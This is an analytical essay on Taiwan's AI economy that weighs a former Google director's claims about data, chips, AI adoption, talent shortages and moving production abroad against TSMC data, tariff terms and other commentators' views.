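All five of his companies are still in the ranking, but the chip companies have gained ground. In the year to March 2026, TSMC's value rose by 101 per cent and Nvidia's by 60 per cent, while Microsoft's and Meta's slipped slightly. Alphabet was the exception among the data companies, rising by 83 per cent. The memory maker SK Hynix, further down the ranking, more than quadrupled in value. PwC noticed investors moving money out of software companies and into businesses with heavy physical assets, the opposite of what one would expect if chips were only a conduit.

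The list is not good evidence for either view, because it doesn't show where a company's profits come from. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and Microsoft from software and cloud computing. Alphabet and Meta fit Chien's description best, because they use what they know about people to sell advertising. The list also leaves out companies that hold a great deal of data and earn little from it.

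The comparison with oil has problems. Oil is used up when it is burned, but many companies can train models on the same web page, so public text is not scarce in the way oil is. Hospital records or a search engine's logs can be scarce, because their owners can keep others out. The owner of an ordinary pipeline also can't charge much if there is another route, whereas TSMC's high gross margin shows that its customers have no easy alternative.

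A year earlier, Chien had made an argument that is easier to defend than the claim that data matters and chips don't. At an industry forum in March 2023, he said Nvidia wanted to be the Microsoft of AI, and that its GPUs needed a complete set of software tools because developers take a long time to learn new technology. He thought such software platforms carried lower risks and higher margins than hardware, according to Lin and Lu in *Former Google director sees long-term needs for Taiwan to cultivate large language models*. Programmers who have spent years with Nvidia's tools are reluctant to switch to another company's chips, which helps Nvidia keep its prices high. On this view, the lesson for Taiwan is that hardware earns more when its seller also controls the software.

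### How much Taiwan uses AI

Chien also told the 2024 forum that Taiwan was slow to use AI. He cited a 2023 survey in which Americans made up about 11 per cent of ChatGPT's users, followed by people in India, Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines, while "few Taiwanese" used it. He called this a gap in knowledge rather than tools, since the tools were available. He warned that companies not yet using AI to read and summarise material for marketing or analysis were already behind.

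The survey doesn't support this, because it shows each country's share of all users, which depends heavily on population. The United States has about 335 million people and Taiwan 23 million. If Taiwanese people had used ChatGPT at the same rate as Americans, they would have made up less than 0.8 per cent of its users, and Taiwan would still have been far down the list. India came second mainly because it has 1.4 billion people.

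Use per person gives a different result. Microsoft estimated that about 28 per cent of working-age people in Taiwan used AI tools in the second half of 2025, almost the same share as in the United States. The share was about 31 per cent in South Korea and about 61 per cent in Singapore. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products and adjusts them for differences in devices and internet access, so small gaps between countries mean little. Taiwan may well have lagged in 2023, but by late 2025 its use was average for a rich economy.

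Chien also cited a Bloomberg ranking of how much countries stood to benefit from AI, which put Taiwan 14th of 33, ahead of Japan and China. He said Taiwan ranked there mainly because of its score for adapting to AI. He attributed that score to Taiwan's strong manufacturing, which had helped it absorb the effects of AI better than economies with more office and knowledge work. Taiwan scored much lower on "innovation" and on "diffusion", the spread of a technology through companies and households.

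He was right to look past the overall rank. A country where AI threatens fewer jobs has less to lose, but that alone doesn't help it gain anything. Yet a ranking built on adaptation, innovation and diffusion can easily miss Taiwan's largest gains so far, which have come from selling AI equipment. With growth forecasts for 2026 of more than 9 per cent, 14th place looks too low as a prediction of who would benefit early. The ranking may still prove a fair warning about what happens when equipment sales slow.

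### A shortage of people who can design AI

By October 2026 Chien had a different complaint. He wrote in his BusinessNext column that Taiwanese companies were using AI reasonably well but couldn't yet lead or design it, and that the main obstacle was a lack of talent. He compared a skilled user to someone who buys an air conditioner and installs it very well, but can't sell that skill or compete with it. If everyone is only a user, he argued, Taiwan becomes good at purchasing but creates little business of its own.

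The comparison is unfair to installers, who do sell their skill. It also undervalues the gains from using a technology. Most countries that grew rich with electricity built few of their own generators, and their factories and households gained by using the power well. A Taiwanese hospital or machine-tool maker could gain in the same way from an American AI model. Chien's point holds better for companies that want to sell AI products abroad, because a foreign competitor can buy the same model and learn the same techniques.

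He expects the advantage of being quick to learn tools to fade within three to five years, after which creativity will matter more. He guesses that 20 in 100 people learn very well, but only one or two in several thousand are truly creative. He partly blames schools, saying that pupils in Taiwan get higher marks for thinking like the teacher, while American children learn early to be different. He gives no data for these impressions. A more concrete worry is that companies may hire fewer beginners as AI takes over simple tasks, which would leave nobody to grow into the senior jobs.

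His case for training specialists dates from the forum of March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council had just announced plans for its own dialogue system, and MediaTek and Academia Sinica had helped release a language model for traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Chien thought Taiwan could hardly compete with the international giants in the short term. He also didn't think the Chinese language gave it much of an advantage. Models break all text into small units called tokens, so they had no great difficulty with Chinese, and many already covered it.

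He still wanted Taiwan to build models and train people, especially in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, where specialists were scarce. Taiwan might one day have needs that the leading companies couldn't meet, and nobody could predict them. The models may never pay for themselves, but a country without specialists can't produce them at short notice. A foreign company might, for example, see little profit in a model that handles Taiwanese Hokkien or follows local legal usage, and a ministry may not want to send confidential files abroad.

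Building a Taiwanese model as insurance is worthwhile only at a reasonable price, and events have strengthened Chien's case. The council's project, later named TAIDE, released a model in 2024 that it had built by training Meta's freely available Llama 2 further on Taiwanese material. This costs far less than training a model from scratch and still gives engineers practice. However, it leaves Taiwan dependent on whoever makes the original model, so it only partly meets Chien's aim of developing designers.

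Academia Sinica also listed a lack of talent among the risks, along with inadequate supporting software and hardware, when it raised its growth forecast for 2026 to 10.16 per cent in July (三立新聞網, *GDP衝10.16%！中研院「8」字吐真言 AI投資動能遠超預期*, 2026). The chip industry's success probably makes the shortage worse for everyone else. A graduate who could work on language models can often earn more at TSMC or MediaTek, and a software start-up has to compete with that salary long before it has comparable profits.

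## How he would move Taiwan from making hardware towards software

In April 2025 Chien gave National Education Radio another interview. A month earlier TSMC had added US$100 billion to its planned investment in the United States, and nobody yet knew what American tariffs Taiwan would face. Many Taiwanese feared that TSMC, their "sacred mountain", was about to move abroad. According to 紀 and 張 in *1%使用者擁99%資源?*, Chien thought that production couldn't leave Taiwan wholesale, and that Taiwan should welcome some relocation because it would ease shortages of energy and labour and push the island towards software and high-end services.

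### Why most suppliers would stay

In his first answer, Chien pointed to servers with Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU. He said Taiwan had the great majority of their suppliers and several hundred thousand skilled workers, and that not every supplier had a gross margin high enough to produce in America. He added that he had seen few companies move that fast in the twenty years since he joined Google.

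The table uses 2024 margins to show how much room each kind of company would have to absorb the cost of moving if it raised production costs by 5 per cent and prices stayed the same. The assembler's margins are Foxconn's.

| From NT$100 of sales | Assembler | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost before the move | NT$94.00 | NT$44.00 |
| Extra cost | NT$4.70 | NT$2.20 |
| Gross profit after the move | NT$1.30 | NT$53.80 |
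| Left after research and overheads | –NT$1.70 | NT$43.80 |

A cost increase of just over 3 per cent would wipe out the assembler's operating profit, whereas TSMC would still make a small one if its production costs doubled.

This overstates the assembler's difficulty, though. Most of the NT$94 it spends goes on GPUs and other parts that cost about the same wherever it assembles them. If its own labour and factory costs are NT$4 and rise by half in Texas, it needs only NT$2 more, and a cloud company that wants American-built racks may well pay that. In the month of Chien's interview, Nvidia announced that Foxconn and Wistron would build its AI systems in Texas. Thin margins therefore haven't kept final assembly in Taiwan. They probably hold back small parts makers more, because those companies would have to pay for a second factory without a large customer to cover the cost.

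The argument is also not very reassuring about TSMC, the company people most feared losing, because TSMC can best afford to move. It told investors in 2025 that its overseas plants would lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later, a reduction it can absorb. The time it takes to build a plant and train people is what slows TSMC down. In July 2021, according to the financial news site 鉅亨網, its then chairman, Mark Liu, expected the first Arizona plant to start volume production in early 2024. It started in late 2024, more than four years after TSMC announced the project.

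### Running Nanjing from Taiwan

Chien used TSMC's plant in Nanjing, China, to explain how Taiwan could keep the most valuable work. During the pandemic, TSMC couldn't send engineers there, so it managed the plant remotely. Chien said the yield (the share of chips that work) went up. According to Chien, Liu described this as leaving the "brain" in Taiwan. Chien concluded that TSMC only had to keep control of the software.

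The account of remote work is credible. In *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*, Zafar reports a TSMC executive's 2021 statement that only equipment engineers had needed to be inside the plants during the pandemic and that others could oversee production from Taiwan or even the United States. Each plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines, too many for people to schedule by hand, so TSMC uses AI to direct them. But some of the expertise is outside Taiwan. In the National Development Council's *CNN Interview with TSMC Chairman Mark Liu*, a Taiwanese government page about the broadcast, Liu describes engineers using augmented reality to work with colleagues in the Netherlands and California during the pandemic.

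Neither account gives a yield for Nanjing, so the claim that it rose rests on Chien's word. Even if it rose, remote management may not have been the cause, since yields usually improve as a plant gains experience. Nanjing was also an easy case, because it made 16-nanometre chips with a process TSMC already knew well from Taiwan. Liu said in July 2021 that a new process had to begin near the research centre, because the two teams work so closely in the early stages. This is a reason to keep the newest production in Taiwan, but it also limits how much TSMC can run from a distance.

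Controlling the software also doesn't give TSMC full control of its Nanjing plant. TrendForce reports that the plant still makes 16- and 28-nanometre chips, but that under tighter American rules TSMC has to help suppliers get case-by-case approval for materials and equipment.

Running a factory remotely is also different from having a software industry. TSMC uses its control systems to make chips, and it earns its money by selling the chips. A software company sells its programs and can serve each new customer at little extra cost. TSMC could sell its factory software too, but that would give rivals part of its advantage.

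Remote work keeps some good jobs in Taiwan, but it replaces only part of what a factory contributes. If a plant in Arizona sells US$100 of chips and pays US$10 for engineering done in Taiwan, only the US$10 counts towards Taiwan's GDP. The profit goes to TSMC's shareholders, most of whom are foreign.

### What the tariffs reward

Chien said that if tariffs on both Taiwan and Southeast Asia ended up high, Taiwanese companies would have to build in America. The terms so far are milder than that. DIGITIMES reported in December 2026 that about 76 per cent of Taiwan's exports to the United States fall under Section 232, a law on imports that affect national security, and the other 24 per cent under Section 301, a law on unfair trade practices.

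Washington had not announced its Section 232 chip tariff by 26 November, but the vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that day that Taiwan had secured a rate of zero within a quota and no more than 15 per cent beyond it, according to *美國「232調查」 鄭麗君：無人機獲15%不疊加為全球最低* (謝, 2026). The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, had explained in September that companies investing in America could import 2.5 times the amount they invested duty-free, 三立新聞網 reported. Building plants in America therefore helps chipmakers keep exporting from Taiwan.

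The draft tariffs under Section 301 work differently. They exempt complete servers and chips, but not power supplies, fans and heat exchangers shipped separately, except those for civil aircraft (羅, 2026, *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*). The main proposed rate is 15 per cent, with an alternative of up to 25 per cent. If an assembler in Texas imports NT$10 of these parts for a NT$100 rack, the tariff at 15 per cent is NT$1.50, half of what Foxconn keeps after overheads. The same rack would enter duty-free if Foxconn finished it in Taiwan. The draft therefore gives companies a reason to keep assembly in Taiwan, though it may change after hearings that begin on 25 January 2027.

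Investment promises have done more than tariffs to draw Taiwanese companies to America. Under the trade deal of January 2026, these companies are to invest US$250 billion there, with another US$250 billion to bring over more of the chip supply chain. In July TSMC raised its plan to US$265 billion and twelve plants for chips and packaging, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Kung's ministry is also planning science parks overseas, where large companies would help smaller suppliers set up at lower cost. If that works, it will weaken Chien's point about thin margins.

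### Arizona and the fear of hollowing out

TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips with yields comparable to Taiwan's, according to the City of Phoenix. Fortune (2024) reported that the plant's early yields were about four percentage points higher than those of similar plants in Taiwan. The need for Taiwan's skilled workers is therefore less of a barrier to relocation than Chien suggested, although roughly half of TSMC's Arizona staff at the time had come from Taiwan.

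The newest technology still reaches Arizona years after Taiwan, which began making 3-nanometre chips in volume at the end of 2022. TSMC's second Arizona plant should start making them in the second half of 2027, moved up from 2028 at the request of American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Packaging is further behind. Brown (2026) reports in *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* that TSMC plans to open an advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. Until then, many of the AI chips it makes there will probably have to cross the Pacific for packaging before they can go into a server.

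Liang-gee Chen, a former science minister, had defended overseas plants on these grounds in 2024. He told the same radio programme that TSMC was borrowing other countries' resources and could earn more by producing near its customers, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center. He saw no danger of Taiwan losing the best technology, because the overseas plants would make 3-nanometre chips while Taiwan was already preparing for 1.4-nanometre ones.

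That reassurance is weaker now. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC broke ground on the plant on 4 December 2026 and that the company's plans for the Arizona site now include A14, the 1.4-nanometre process Chen gave as an example of what Taiwan would keep. Taiwan may well stay ahead, since the new plant has no public production date and TSMC has already announced A14's successor, A13.

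Weng Lu-chung, a Taiwanese academic who teaches in the United States, warned a few days later that Taiwan's core industry could be hollowed out if essential skills and packaging followed the factories abroad. His warning came during the smuggling affair around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳風波延燒！他示警「美國正在做2件事」憂：台灣核心產業被掏空*, Weng wants the government to draw strategic red lines around research and talent. Chien also wants research and talent to stay in Taiwan, so they disagree mainly about whether that will happen without government action. Weng has the better case, because engineers and packaging specialists work best near the machines, and Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) puts the eventual workforce at the Arizona site at more than 18,000.

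Hollowing out would mean that Taiwan's own industry shrinks or falls behind, and there is no sign of that yet. TSMC is expanding at home as well. Because of that expansion, though, the American plants don't free much electricity or labour for software companies. They only keep demand in Taiwan from rising faster. That still helps somewhat, because Taiwan generates more of its power from imported gas than from any other source and can store less gas than Japan or South Korea, as AmCham Taiwan, the American chamber of commerce there, pointed out in 2026.

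Chien also argued that people in countries with few children go into high-end services, not manufacturing. But South Korea has one of the world's lowest birth rates, and manufacturing still makes up about a quarter of its economy. In Taiwan, the chip companies' high salaries also give engineers a strong reason to stay in manufacturing.

### Buying companies while Taiwan is famous

Chien also thought TSMC's fame would help Taiwanese companies buy companies abroad. People had once got to know Finland through Nokia, he said, and had now got to know Taiwan through TSMC. He expected acquisitions to be easier because foreigners saw Taiwan as both skilled and rich.

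An acquisition can bring in programmers, customers and a sales network that would take years to build. Appier, where Chien is a director, bought the French advertising start-up AdCreative.ai in 2025. The deal was small, but it is the kind of purchase his argument depends on.

A good reputation may get a buyer a meeting, but it doesn't settle the price or win government approval. The Taiwanese wafer maker GlobalWafers had to give up its purchase of the German company Siltronic in 2022 because the German government hadn't cleared it in time. A buyer also has to run what it buys. Taiwan's BenQ took over Siemens's mobile-phone business in 2005, and the German unit was insolvent a year later. Both buyers were hardware companies buying hardware businesses. A contract manufacturer that bought a software company would know even less about the business, and the software company's best programmers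 could leave.

Chien also wanted Taiwan to sell more of its own products while the United States was removing Chinese suppliers. Drones are a promising example. According to 謝, Taiwanese drones face an American tariff of 15 per cent, the lowest in the world, while Chinese drones face at least 50 per cent. A drone needs software to fly and to interpret what its camera records, so a company selling the whole machine could charge for the hardware and the software.

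### Software for existing hardware

By November 2026 Chien was describing a narrower route, telling founders at Meet Taipei that they didn't have to make hardware themselves and should think about how software and AI could make existing hardware smarter, BusinessNext reported. He said global business in Taiwan mostly involves hardware, alone or combined with software, while companies that sell only software lack a supporting network, according to 數位時代's *EP 323. AI時代矽谷流行一人創業，但台灣適合團隊打拚，為什麼？* (2026).

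He contrasted this with Silicon Valley. Of 100 start-ups that the investor Y Combinator chose in 2026, 19 consisted of one person working with AI tools. He thinks one-person start-ups suit a place with a huge market and professional services nearby. Hardware needs a team, which he called both Taiwan's advantage and its limit.

The Taiwanese start-up Serval Robotics, which exhibited at the fair, may be an example of what he has in mind. A customer specifies how much a robot must carry, what ground it will cross and how long its battery should last. Serval's AI system narrows down the requirements and simulates designs with wheels, tracks or legs, and the company then builds a prototype. Serval hopes to cut development time from more than a year to between a few weeks and three months. It is negotiating with an American customer over a six-legged robot that would inspect cramped spaces under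 houses, and is talking to Taiwanese makers of motors and other parts.

This route fits Taiwan better than a general move into software, because a company like Serval benefits from having parts makers nearby. But Chien also welcomes relocation, and such a start-up would lose much of this advantage if the parts makers followed final assembly to Texas. Little would change for it if only final assembly moved.

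Others in Taiwan have reached similar conclusions. Chen said in 2024 that Taiwan was strong in both hardware and software and would become the world's most important supplier if it combined them. According to DIGITIMES, Tung Tzu-hsien, chairman of the contract manufacturer Pegatron, said in July 2026 that Taiwan's next step should be applications, meaning products that put AI to practical use. His view is notable because his own business is hardware. Neither he nor Chen explained why software companies had found it so hard to grow.

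Sega Cheng, who runs iKala, where Chien has been a director, did explain it to Wu in an interview for *Taiwan's AI dichotomy*. "Taiwan doesn't really have an AI industry," he said in July 2024. Money, government support and engineers go to electronics, and many so-called AI software companies are system integrators that build solutions for particular manufacturing processes. Such work doesn't spread easily to other countries. A program that finds scratches on one factory's circuit boards may need months of changes before it works in the next factory, so each new customer brings new costs. System integration may be a step up for an assembler, as Chien argued, but Cheng's experience suggests that it can leave a software company stuck doing custom work.

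Cheng's remedy was to aim for international markets from the start, as iKala did in Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. He saw no need for a Taiwanese language model, which Chien had wanted as insurance.

### Who would pay and who would buy

Chien has not said where the money for the shift would come from. Hardware companies have plenty, but their shareholders may prefer another factory that already has orders over a software venture that could fail. Angel funds like his own don't pay for years of expansion abroad. The government could help. AmCham Taiwan, some of whose members would gain from selling AI that runs on devices such as robots and PCs, recommends grants, vouchers and tax breaks for it. In June 2026 Hsu Yung-jen, who heads the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence, spoke in London of making Taiwan a power in both software and hardware, but CNA reported that Taiwan still had problems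 with institutions, talent and investment.

He is also vague about the workers who would move from hardware to software. A technician whose factory job moves to Arizona can't become a programmer in a few months, and the new software jobs may go to recent graduates instead.

The choice of market matters just as much. Taiwan is too small to support many large software companies, so most of their customers would have to be abroad. AI servers are Taiwan's biggest success, but they leave little room for Taiwanese software, because Nvidia supplies the programming tools and the cloud companies write most of the rest themselves. Robots, drones and industrial computers offer more room, since many of their buyers want a machine that works as soon as they switch it on. So far, though, Taiwan sells far less of these than of servers.
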